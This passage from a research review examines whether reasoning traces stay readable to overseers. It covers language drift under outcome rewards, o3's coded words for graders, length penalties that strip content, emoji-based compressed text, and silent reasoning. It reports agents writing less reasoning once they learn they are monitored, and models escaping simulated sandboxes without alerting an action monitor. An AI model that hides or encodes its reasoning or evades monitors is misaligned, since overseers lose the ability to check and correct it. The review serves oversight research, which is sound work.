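Here, the drift measures only how much more reliable the model is than people. The trade-off is tiny, since a drift limit of 1 would add about two wrong answers in a million. The theorem guarantees that a looser limit allows some gain, but not that the gain is big enough to matter. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge they don't know how steep the trade-off is in practice.

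They also acknowledge that drift can come entirely from changed answers, but argue that this still counts as language drift. On a problem that people usually get wrong, a human-like trace supports a wrong answer. If a model keeps writing such traces but answers correctly, the traces must have come to mean something else. That seems right for such a model, but a different model could write a correct argument in plain English that people wouldn't have thought of. The definition counts this as drift too, because people would rarely write it.

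A more basic problem with applying the theorem to readability is that Sullivan and Koller allow a model to be any assignment of probabilities to traces and answers. A model that always writes "Let me work this out carefully" and then gives the right answer earns the full reward with a perfectly readable trace. A real network may need its trace to reach the answer, and plain wording may make that harder. Whether it does is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't address. Sullivan and Koller plan to test the theorem but haven't yet. The evidence they cite is DeepSeek's finding that a reward for keeping to one language made traces more readable but lowered performance.

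### A comparison on school mathematics

Sullivan and Koller tested their explanation of when drift happens in an experiment. If a base model (one that has had only pretraining) can already do a task, RLVR can mostly make its successful behaviour more frequent, which researchers call sharpening. If the task is new to the model, RLVR has to find new behaviour, and they suggest that new ways of writing appear as a side effect.

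They trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. They trained each model in five separate runs with RLVR and five with SFT, using different random seeds, for 30 runs in all. Three other small models then read the opening parts of each trace, without the question, and guessed the writer's final answer. A guess counted if it matched that answer, even if the answer was wrong. This is close to Roytburg and colleagues' method, but it reduces the credit a reader gets for solving the problem independently.

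The base models tended to answer the question and then invent new ones, so the accuracy before training counts a problem as solved if either the first or the last answer was right. The legibility gap is the area between the RLVR and SFT curves, and a negative gap means readers did better with the SFT traces.

| Base model | Accuracy before training | After RLVR | After SFT | Legibility gap, best versions | Legibility gap, similar accuracy |
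|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The results fit the hypothesis. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and about two thirds of its measured improvement came from learning to stop after answering. It was also the only model whose traces were at least as legible after RLVR as after SFT. Llama and Gemma had much more to learn, and their RLVR traces were harder to follow even when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy.

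The gap could also be negative because SFT made the traces clearer, even if RLVR didn't make them worse. SFT taught the models to imitate tidy worked solutions, and the gap compares RLVR with SFT rather than with the model before training. Qwen's initial style may have been close to the worked solutions, which would leave SFT little to improve. Because the three models differ in many ways, the experiment can't separate the effect of a familiar task from that of a good starting style.

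The drift in these traces is also mild. In one problem, a groomer charges $100 and gives a 30% discount. Llama's RLVR trace calls the $100 "the total cost of the dog", then subtracts the discount correctly. Gemma writes "Chicken sausages are 38." A person can follow both, although the first is misleading about what the $100 pays for. Sullivan and Koller say that none of these traces is nearly as illegible as some traces from frontier models. They also found that separately trained Llama and Gemma models read one another's traces less well after RLVR than after SFT, which suggests that training runs can drift in different directions.

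### Old words with new meanings

Most of the evidence from deployed models concerns OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and its successors. In March 2026, OpenAI described how o3's reasoning changed during reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. The model reasoned more and more about how someone might be grading or monitoring it, which OpenAI calls metagaming. The words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" became more frequent and increasingly referred to graders or overseers outside the scenario the model was in.

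OpenAI's researchers needed extensive manual review to notice these terms. They are easy to miss because each is an ordinary English word in an ordinary place. A judge looking for gibberish has no reason to lower the score, and a reader who takes "scoreboard" literally may miss that the model is thinking about its reward. Someone who has read hundreds of these traces is more likely to recognize what the terms mean.

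The word "Redwood" shows how this can mislead even specialists. When the evaluation organisation METR tested GPT-5, it reported that the model sometimes wrongly attributed the test to groups such as Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI found that o3's traces used "Redwood" for almost anything connected with safety or evaluation, and used it more often than "OpenAI". In the test where the word was most frequent, it appeared about 0.35 times per 1,000 tokens. If GPT-5 used "Redwood" in the same way, it may not have been mistaken about who was testing it.

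Other words look strange at once, such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadow", which o3 sometimes repeats in passages with no clear meaning. Schoen and colleagues, who tested o3 for scheming in 2025, compared its vocabulary with web text from 2017 and found that o3 used "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often. Such words were more common when o3 answered graduate science questions than in alignment tests, so they aren't just a reaction to being tested for alignment.

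The repetition and the shifts in meaning may have different causes. Researchers with access to versions of o3 from before its safety training report much less repetition but the same shifts in meaning. This suggests that later training made the repetition worse, even though it included supervised fine-tuning on the traces themselves. But later training didn't create all of the strange vocabulary, since a trace that OpenAI published from late in the capabilities training already contains the phrase "The final reward of this conversation (makes illusions) may test".

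Language mixing has increased in at least one later model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. The count excludes foreign words in the Latin alphabet, so it may understate the mixing.

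Apollo reported that the foreign words often made sense as replacements for English ones, so a multilingual monitor could probably follow many of them. But the foreign words were more frequent when the reasoning had deteriorated into repetitive loops, where knowing the language may not help much.

Outside OpenAI, the evidence is more contested. Jose (2025) tested 14 models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* and found that DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases and random words before giving a coherent answer. Claude models were more legible. According to Sullivan and Koller, performance fell considerably when Jose removed the illegible passages. This suggests that the passages were useful to the model.

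This is hard to reconcile with R1's nearly perfect score from Emmons and colleagues' judge, although that judge graded only solved problems and the two studies used different questions and grading methods. Other researchers who have read many R1 traces also describe them as mostly ordinary English. Some suspected that the companies hosting the model had caused Jose's results, but his later checks suggest that hosting can't explain all of them.

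### Is drift the default?

People in this debate disagree about whether outcome rewards usually change the meanings of words enough to hinder oversight if developers do nothing to prevent it. Almost none of them expect a model to invent a whole new language.

Researchers who think that training a model to get answers right makes its reasoning drift from ordinary language regard o3 before its safety training as the best evidence. It is a frontier model, its developers could compare versions from different stages of training, and its vocabulary changed while it was learning to get answers right. R1-Zero, which had no supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces before reinforcement learning, also mixed languages in its reasoning and was hard to read. DeepSeek then added supervised fine-tuning on readable traces when it made R1.

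On this view, readable traces from other companies prove little, because outsiders rarely know what pressure the developers applied. Anthropic, for example, says it used to train directly on its models' traces and stopped with Claude 4.5. But the newer models still learned from older models' traces before reinforcement learning.

Developers can also put training pressure on reasoning traces by accident. OpenAI unintentionally let graders see some models' traces during training, a case discussed in Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI concluded that this probably had no substantial effect on monitorability, and the review largely accepts its evidence. Developers may shape traces even when graders can't see them, since *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training a model to give safe-looking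 answers can make its traces look safe too.

The opposing view is that o3 is an outlier. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, Gemini and Grok models all seem to write more readable traces, including some that are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning. If outcome rewards generally pushed models away from English, the strongest models should write the strangest traces, but comparisons between companies don't show that. Researchers who hold this view think reinforcement learning can produce readable traces if the model has a good starting point. They see o3's repeated words as a fault in its training, since writing "disclaim" twice in a row is inefficient.

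They also point out that apparent shorthand is often an imitation of human notes. On some puzzles, DeepSeek V3.2 shortens "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs". Each full word is one token and each abbreviation is two, so the abbreviations save letters, as they would in handwritten notes, but use more tokens. Some models also make Chinese spelling mistakes typical of people using a phonetic keyboard, such as writing 到 for 道, which sounds the same. Neither habit would help a model that was developing its own efficient code.

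If hidden pressure can explain any readable trace, then no readable trace from a closed model could count against the claim that drift is the default. The known pressure on o3 also didn't make its reasoning readable. But the opposing argument's comparison between companies also lacks evidence about hidden training, so it doesn't show whether readable traces come from a good starting point or from unreported training on traces. "A fault in its training" could become an equally convenient explanation for any model that does drift.

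GPT-5 uses some of the same odd words as o3, but it may not be a separate case of drift. Some researchers suspect that OpenAI trained it partly on o3's reasoning traces, in which case it picked up the words from those traces.

### Where a model gets its habits

Open models allow a better test because outsiders can examine each stage of training. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the habit of writing "wait" before reconsidering a step. Many people had taken this as a sign that reinforcement learning teaches models to reflect.

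Kou and colleagues studied 18 runs that applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on competition mathematics rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but only one of the 18 models began to use the word much. One model's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, but it wrote "wait" only four times in 2.4 million tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 models trained on reasoning traces began to use the word, although their base models had not.

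A model's reasoning can start to drift from ordinary language during mid-training, the stage after the first stage of pretraining, which uses more specialised data. For OLMo-3, whose developers released versions from throughout its training, that data included reasoning traces. Its use of "wait" rose from 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens before mid-training to 4.03 after it.

This is good evidence for inheritance, but reinforcement learning didn't leave the inherited word alone. When OLMo-3's base model went directly into reinforcement learning:

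- its rate of "wait" rose from 4.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 tokens
- the share of cases written in the standard form, "Wait," with a capital and a comma, fell from 88.9% to 37.5%
- sentences beginning with the word shrank from an average of 11.8 words to 6.1.

Reinforcement learning also changed how well "wait" signaled a mistake. Kou and colleagues inserted arithmetic mistakes into some partial solutions and let the model continue. Before reinforcement learning, "wait" followed 47.1% of the solutions with a mistake and 19.9% of those without one. Afterwards, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. The word had become a better signal of mistakes but also produced more false alarms, so a monitor that had learned what "wait" meant in the earlier version would need to relearn it.

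The method of reinforcement learning also mattered, since a different recipe applied to the same OLMo-3 base model slightly reduced the rate of "wait". In another experiment, Kou and colleagues used 512 example traces to teach a small Qwen model to write "wait" 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model didn't write it once in 3 million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. A readable style learned from a few hundred examples might disappear just as easily, though nobody has shown that losing one word makes a trace harder to read.

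These findings suggest that both sides of the dispute are partly right. Models mostly inherit their style, and outcome rewards can then strengthen, weaken or erase it. But "wait" kept roughly its English meaning throughout, and the experiment doesn't reproduce anything like o3's "watchers". The models also had at most 32 billion parameters and trained on English mathematics.

A model's training before reinforcement learning can affect whether its reasoning matches its answer, as well as how that reasoning is worded. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, researchers fine-tuned a model to play chess before training it with reinforcement learning. When the fine-tuning taught it to predict only the best move, its reasoning after reinforcement learning was inconsistent with the move it chose. A model fine-tuned on sequences of moves played about as well, and its reasoning matched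 its moves.

RLVR can even make traces more useful to a monitor for a while. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small reasoning models for 800 steps on different kinds of task. They put hints in test questions and checked whether a monitor could tell from the trace when a hint had influenced the answer. Their score multiplies the share of influenced answers the monitor catches by the share of uninfluenced answers it clears, so 80% and 75% would give 0.60.

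| Training tasks | Largest gain in the first 300 steps | Further change from that peak by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All types together | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are probably somewhat overstated, since each comes from the best version in the first 300 steps. Still, they show that outcome rewards don't have to reduce monitorability from the start. A mixture of tasks gave the largest total gain. This resembles Jacob and colleagues' game, where a second task stabilised meanings, although Xiong and colleagues measured monitorability rather than word meanings.

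Both models had learned from long reasoning traces before the experiment, which is supposed to keep reasoning readable. Better performance didn't reliably bring better monitorability, and in some domains the two were negatively correlated. Allowing longer responses during training sometimes improved performance while reducing the gain in monitorability.

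## When reasoning is compressed, what could a trained reader still recover?

Compression shortens a model's reasoning, whereas language drift changes its wording. Developers often train for short traces because every token takes computing time. A trace can shrink through recoding, where a shorter code carries the same content, or through omission, where some of the content is left out. Training can help a reader undo only the recoding, by learning the code, because omitted content isn't in the text.

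### Eight routes and a codebook

Suppose a model that plans deliveries has to choose one of eight routes, which all look equally likely to the overseer. Identifying the route takes three bits of information, because three yes-or-no questions can narrow eight options to one. The table shows how many bits the overseer still lacks after reading different traces, which is the remaining uncertainty in Xu and colleagues' theory of usable information.

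| Trace | Bits lacking without the codebook | Bits lacking with the codebook |
|---|---|---|
| "Take route 6." | 0 | 0 |
| "Kestrel." (the model's code word for route 6) | 3 | 0 |
| "Take one of the two coastal routes." | 1 | 1 |
| "Heron." (the code word for the two coastal routes) | 3 | 1 |
| No trace | 3 | 3 |

The codebook lets a reader of "Kestrel" recover three more bits. It doesn't help with the plain-English trace about the two coastal routes, which is already clear but leaves information out. "Heron" is in code and also leaves information out, so the overseer can recover two bits with the codebook but can get the third only if the model writes more.

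A trace can omit a sentence without losing content if the reader can work out what it said from the rest. In the trace about the traveller and his train, the Chinese for "twenty-five minutes left" could be removed because the reader can still subtract 9:15 from 9:40. A specialist can fill much larger gaps in the same way, so a chemist may be able to follow every step of a trace that everyone else finds incomplete.

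A trained reader might also learn the model's habits. Suppose that once the model has narrowed the choice to the coast, it takes route 5 nine times out of ten and route 6 otherwise. After reading that the model will take a coastal route, a reader who knows this lacks, on average, only 0.47 bits of information about which one. But this reader is guessing from the model's habits, because the trace still doesn't contain the answer. When the model does take route 6, this reader is more surprised (3.3 bits) than one who thought both routes equally likely (1 bit). Overseers are often looking for unusual choices like this, and a reader who fills gaps using the model's habits could be the worst at recovering them.

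An overseer who can't follow a short trace may not know whether the model left content out or wrote it in a code the overseer hasn't learned. If any reader can reliably recover the content from the text, it was there, but even if every reader fails, the model may have used a code that nobody has learned yet. Tests with real readers therefore give only a lower bound on what a trace contains.

### How a length penalty works

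Pure RLVR scores only the answer, so a long trace doesn't lower the model's reward. But the model has to run once for every token, so long traces cost the developer more and make the user wait longer. Developers can therefore add a length penalty, a term in the training reward that lowers the score of long responses.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, a follow-up to their paper on the information gap, used a penalty adapted from one that Li and colleagues designed. The model answers the same question several times, and response $i$ gets the reward

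$$r_i=c_i-g\,p_i,\qquad p_i=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{n_i-m}{M-m}\Big)$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $n_i$ is the length of the response, and $m$ and $M$ are the median and maximum lengths in the group. The penalty $p_i$ is 0 up to the median length and rises steadily to 1 at the maximum. The switch $g$ is 1 if every response in the group is correct and 0 otherwise.

If eight correct responses are 400, 500, 600, 700, 800, 900, 1,000 and 1,500 tokens long, the median is 750, and the four shortest keep their full reward of 1. The 900-token response gets 0.8, the 1,000-token response gets 0.67, and the 1,500-token response gets 0, the same as a wrong answer. The length penalty applies only when all eight answers are correct.

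The switch protects long reasoning on questions that the model still sometimes gets wrong. On questions it always gets right, the pressure to be shorter has no fixed stopping point, because the median falls as the responses get shorter, and a length that was safe early in training is later penalized. The pressure stops only when all the responses to a question are the same length or one of the answers is wrong.

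The formula counts tokens and checks answers, so it treats recoding and omission alike. Some codes, such as "Dg" for "Dog", save no tokens. Giving an ordinary word a private meaning would save many more. But the easiest way to save tokens is often to leave something out, especially content the answer doesn't depend on. In the trace about the train, "don't tell the user yet" adds tokens without helping to work out whether the traveller can catch it. If the model can withhold the information without first writing that it will, the penalty favours omitting that phrase, which removes the evidence from the trace without changing the behaviour.

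Some developers avoid optimising reasoning traces directly because doing so could stop the traces reflecting the model's reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that OpenAI has reaffirmed a commitment not to do this with its frontier reasoning models, and gives making traces shorter as an example of optimisation that could have this effect.

### What compression did to GPT-OSS-120B

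Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B with the penalty for 200 steps on graduate science questions. They then tested it on the 198 graduate science questions in GPQA-Diamond, 60 problems from the American mathematics competition AIME, and the broad multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. They collected four traces for each question.

A judge model, GPT-5.6-Luna, used Emmons and colleagues' prompts to score every trace from 0 to 4 for legibility ($L$) and for coverage ($C$). The monitorability score for a trace is the geometric mean of the two, $\sqrt{LC}$, so a trace needs both to score well. For example, a perfectly clear trace with none of the necessary steps would score 0.

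| Test | Before compression | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| AIME | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

Scores fell on all three tests, and fell most on GPQA-Diamond, which is closest to the training questions. The drops were small compared with how much shorter the traces became. On GPQA-Diamond, the average trace shrank from 70.8 sentences to 24.1.

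Much of the text lost in compression may have had little effect on the model's final answer. Anwar and colleagues also looked for passages that changed the probability of that answer by a set amount. Before compression, 41.9% of the GPQA-Diamond traces contained at least one such passage, and afterwards 37.4% did. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the true share may not have changed, even though compression removed two thirds of the sentences.

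The choice between plain writing and trained readers depends partly on how much of the fall in monitorability came from lost coverage and how much from lost legibility. The combined score doesn't separate the two. The fall on GPQA-Diamond could mean that coverage dropped from about 3.6 to about 3.0 while every trace stayed perfectly legible, or that legibility dropped by the same amount while coverage stayed perfect.

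Other evidence suggests that compression reduced coverage, meaning that the model left steps out. Anwar and colleagues describe the experiment as one about coverage lost to compression. The number of sentences fell steeply, as it would if the model omitted steps, although a dense sentence can sometimes replace three loose ones. When the researchers later tried to repair the compressed model, simply rewarding it for writing more worked about as well as their own method, which is consistent with the model having skipped steps. If it did skip them, a trained reader couldn't undo most of the damage, since coverage is already scored as if the text had been decoded.

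The test questions also limit what the small falls can show, because an exam question gives a model little to hide and coverage counts only the steps needed for the answer. A model could keep all of those steps and drop every remark about the user, the test or its own plans without lowering its coverage score. Anwar and colleagues similarly argue, more generally, that training for short reasoning that is sufficient for the task can remove information a monitor needs.

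Some researchers consider missing information a particularly serious problem, because a reasoning trace that contains no information beyond the question is useless to every monitor. Teaching a reader how the model writes helps only when the information is in the trace but hard to understand.

The link between length and oversight also appears without any penalty. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. A developer could therefore get traces that are easier to monitor by running a smaller model with more reasoning instead of a larger model with less, but the extra tokens make this more expensive. Longer traces also had higher transfer utility for Roytburg and colleagues' weak readers.

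### Text that models can read and people can't

GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning seems to have lost mostly content. Models that had to preserve the content, but didn't have to keep it readable, help show how far recoding could go.

Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, asked models to compress documents for other models. Their prompts encouraged the models to take short words from any language and to replace phrases with symbols and emoji, while keeping the details recoverable without a codebook. They call the result BabelTele. In a similar style, the reasoning about the traveller might look like this invented example:

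> 9:15→🚆9:40=25′<🚶30′∴✗ 🤐👤 →🚕

Many people could work out that the traveller will miss the train and should take a taxi. The two emoji in the middle are harder to interpret, and might mean "don't tell the user yet" or "the user hasn't replied".

Zhu and colleagues measured how far BabelTele departs from normal writing using perplexity, which reflects how badly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, or three bits. Across eight models, the original passages had perplexities between 7 and 15 (about three to four bits per token), while the BabelTele versions had perplexities between 109 and 301 (about seven to eight bits). High perplexity alone doesn't show that the text is dense with meaning, since random characters are hard to predict too.

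They therefore tested comprehension by having university students and Gemini 3.1 Pro answer three multiple-choice questions on each of ten long passages, using the originals and BabelTele versions. With BabelTele, the students' accuracy dropped while Gemini's stayed high. The comparison is small, with only 30 questions, but it shows that text can be opaque to ordinary human readers and still useful to a model. The students hadn't been taught the notation, so the test doesn't show how much of it a person could learn to read.

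Tests with models were much larger, covering 2,128 questions about long passages and 2,586 about meeting records. Zhu and colleagues report that BabelTele kept 99.5% of the meaning, by their measure, at 27.9% of the original length. Heavier compression often led the reading model to reason for longer before it answered, which offset some of the tokens saved. Ordinary summaries had a similar effect.

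They also had models read one another's BabelTele. The table gives accuracy on 214 questions for three of the readers:

| Reader | Original text | Written by DeepSeek | By Gemini | By GPT-5.4 | By Claude | By Qwen | By Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 94% | 79% | 83% | 90% | 90% | 79% | 70% |
| Gemini | 97% | 88% | 88% | 93% | 93% | 86% | 77% |
| GPT | 94% | 83% | 83% | 93% | 91% | 76% | 71% |

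Which model wrote the text mattered more than whether the writer and reader were the same model. DeepSeek did worse on its own text than on GPT-5.4's, and Gemini understood DeepSeek's text better than DeepSeek did. This is evidence against each model having a private code, since a model should read its own code best. The amount each model cut may partly explain the differences between writers. On another set of documents, GPT-5.4 removed about 75% of the text and Gemini more than 95%. But Kimi's text was the hardest for all three readers even though Kimi removed less than Gemini, so the amount cut isn't the whole explanation.

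These results are encouraging for the policy of training readers. A capable monitor may need no special training to follow an improvised code, because it learned from much of the same text as the model that wrote it. But the writers were prompted to keep the content recoverable, and a length penalty includes no such instruction. The passages were also documents rather than reasoning. Finally, BabelTele looks strange, while o3's "watchers" passes for ordinary English, so a monitor that expands "🤐👤" may still do nothing useful with "watchers".

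A code can lose content unnoticed even when its writer wants others to understand it. In *SemanticZip*, Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026) compressed five requests, such as planning a trip to Lisbon, into several formats and asked a language model to list the facts in each version without seeing the original. The score was the share of important facts the model recovered, weighted by importance. Concise prose saved 19.1% of the tokens and scored 0.956. A symbolic shorthand saved 46.5% and scored 0.802. A version with emoji did worse than the shorthand on both measures, saving 34.7% and scoring 0.698.

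With the shorthand, 97.5% of the facts the model listed were correct. Its errors were mostly omissions. This would be a problem for an overseer who relies on a translator, because a translation can be fluent and accurate in every sentence and still omit a fifth of what mattered. In the shorthand for the Lisbon trip, "!car" means that the traveller doesn't want a rental car, and only the exclamation mark conveys the refusal.

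Trukhina and Vashkelis recommend writing negations, refusals, exact numbers and safety limits in full, and compressing only predictable background. They wrote the examples, the codes and the lists of facts for their pilot study themselves, so the exact scores mean little outside it. The scores also combine facts that the code didn't contain with facts that the reader failed to decode, so a reader trained on the shorthand might have recovered some of the missing fifth.

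### Reasoning without a trace

At the extreme, a model writes no reasoning and works out the answer inside the network. Researchers measure how much models can solve this way by giving them problems and not letting them write any working.

Models' ability to reason without writing out their steps has grown quickly. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the AI Security Institute's December findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute had tested earlier was about six minutes. Both figures estimate the problems' difficulty for people, not the time the models took.

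In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, and colleagues there found that models reason better without a written trace when their base models have lower perplexity on ordinary text, and that some architecture changes also help. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity goes with better reasoning without a trace, and asks all frontier developers to publish this relationship for their own models.

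If they are right, models get better at reasoning silently as pretraining lowers their perplexity, even if no developer intends it. A developer who used no length penalties and kept every trace in plain English would still get a model with some of this ability.

The OpenAI team also studied how well models can control what goes into their traces. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase this ability. The team calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the model's release, quotes Pachocki, who wrote elsewhere that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

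Looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before producing each token, could help a model reason silently. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice. Each token therefore takes 44 steps, but the model stores only 22 sets of weights. Astra reportedly uses loops too, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. Pachocki has said only that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and Raschka notes that this would also be true of a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

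For oversight, the number of steps between one token and the next probably matters more than whether the layers repeat. Loops are a particular worry because a developer might be able to add more of them after training, when adding ordinary layers would be much harder. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure the longest chain of steps an architecture can carry out without putting anything into words. Developers can calculate this before they train a model, when the design is still easy to change. The measure complements tests of what the finished model can do without writing out its reasoning, since a model may not learn to use all the depth it has.

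The steps inside the network produce numerical states, and researchers have converted the state after a loop in small looped models into a likely next word. This gives an overseer a series of isolated guesses rather than a connected argument. Reading these states is also a different skill from reading a compressed trace, so learning a model's shorthand wouldn't teach it.

A model that can work without writing out its reasoning won't necessarily do so when it is free to write. Anwar and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon, which generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when told to. In the AI Security Institute's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. Overseers therefore still have some reasoning to read on long tasks.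 More worryingly, 凤凰网 reports that in OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they learned that they were being monitored.

When a trace is missing, an overseer can still watch what the model does. The institute tested this by having models try to escape from simulated sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what a model can reach) while a monitor checked only their actions. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure is for a pre-release version with its safeguards off and excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

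Plainer writing and better reading don't help when the reasoning isn't written down. If a model silently picks one of the eight routes, every reader lacks the three bits needed to identify which one. Requiring the model to write out its steps may not help, because Emmons and colleagues' warning about traces from easy problems applies to any problem a model can solve without notes, and the range of such problems is growing.

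## How can training keep reasoning readable, and what does it cost?

On long tasks, models still write out much of their reasoning, so developers can train them to write it in a way ordinary readers can follow. What they give up by doing so depends heavily on the intended reader. The simplest method requires only that the words be in the reader's language.

### A reward for staying in one language

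When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, it rewarded correct answers in a required format and put no other constraint on the reasoning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, suggest that the model mixed English with Chinese because its base model had learned mostly from text in those two languages. For R1, they added a language-consistency reward:

$$r_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words of the trace in the target language}}{\text{all words of the trace}}$$

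DeepSeek adds this number to the rest of the reward. Leaving aside the format reward, a right answer earns 2 if its trace is entirely in English and 1.95 if the trace is 95% English.

That looks like a trivial difference, but the training method rescales it. The model answers each question 16 times, and training pushes it towards or away from response $i$ according to

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

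Suppose only one of the 16 traces mixes languages, and its answer is right. If eight of the other answers are wrong, correctness matters most, and the mixed trace gets 0.91 while the other right answers get 1.01. If all 16 answers are right, only the language differs, and the mixed trace gets −3.87, the same as a single wrong answer among 15 right ones would get. The pressure to keep to one language is therefore strongest on questions the model already answers reliably, and much weaker on hard questions, where the model is more likely to need its written reasoning.

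This reward helps readers who know the target language. It doesn't depend on what the words mean, so o3's "watchers" would receive the full reward. In the trace about the traveller and his train, the model could raise its score just as much by deleting the Chinese sentence meaning "don't tell the user yet" as by translating it.

DeepSeek tested a reward for consistent language on a model with 7 billion parameters. The language of the model's traces gradually became less consistent without the reward but stayed stable with it. Performance with the reward was about the same in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. Sullivan and Koller cite this loss in support of their theorem, but it was small and was measured in only one small model.

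The reward may also have changed the form of the mixing more than its frequency. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, gave both DeepSeek models 500 mathematics problems in Chinese. R1, the model trained with the reward, switched languages on 27.1% of them, while R1-Zero did so on only 10.9%. But R1 wrote a smaller share of its tokens in the other language (0.38% against 0.82%), which would make sense for a reward that counts words and ignores switches. Li and colleagues instead suggest that R1-Zero switched on so few problems because they always had the models choose the most probable token.

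### Does mixing languages help a model reason?

If mixing languages is useful, suppressing it should reduce accuracy. Li and colleagues tested this on QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba model that switched languages on 77.4% of the Chinese problems. When they blocked every English word token as the model wrote, so that it could reason only in Chinese and mathematical notation, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points.

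Some of the language switches have an obvious purpose. For example, the model wrote "undefined" in the middle of a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero. The English word is a single token, while the two Chinese alternatives take two tokens each, and one of them can also mean "meaningless". The model also switched when it was stuck, and those switches often didn't lead to a solution.

On fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, by contrast, the model did better when it had to stay in Chinese. The researchers also acknowledge that blocking tokens is crude and may itself lower accuracy. They then trained a small network to predict from the model's internal state whether a switch would help, and used it to block some switches and force others. Accuracy rose by 1.62 points on the 500 problems and 2.92 on the exam questions, though the gains varied a lot between repeats. So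 the model's own language mixing seems to have been useful on some problems but far from optimal.

*Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026) looked at far more languages, across more than 80,000 traces. Right answers were more common when English dominated the reasoning and when the foreign words carried the right meaning, and less common when the model switched languages often. These associations don't show that changing how a model mixes languages would change its accuracy. But mixing with accurate words and few switches is probably also the easiest for a bilingual reader to follow, so an overseer with a bilingual monitor may have little reason to forbid it.

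The cost can be much higher when the reader's language is one in which the model reasons badly. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, tested models in 11 languages, including Swahili and Telugu. They started each trace with a sentence, in the user's language, announcing that the model would think in that language. For a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, the results were:

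| Questions | Traces in the requested language | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 94% → 99% | 70% → 72% |
| Graduate science | 42% → 97% | 40% → 33% |
| Competition mathematics | 46% → 98% | 26% → 17% |

The constraint didn't affect accuracy on the easy questions, but it reduced accuracy by about a third on the hardest. The model did better when it reasoned in English, even on questions in other languages, so much of this loss probably arose because it had seen little reasoning in most of those languages during training. Training a smaller model on 100 example traces in Japanese, Thai or Telugu also made it reason in that language more often, but accuracy still fell. Making a trace readable would therefore reduce accuracy much more for a user who reads only Telugu than for an overseer who reads English.

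### Writing for a small checker

A reasoning trace can be entirely in English and still be hard to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, addressed this problem at OpenAI by training a large model, the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. The prover solved school mathematics problems and did all its working in the solution that the verifier read.

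They first trained a prover with rewards only for right answers. Its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. The game that was meant to prevent this has several rounds, and each round works like this:

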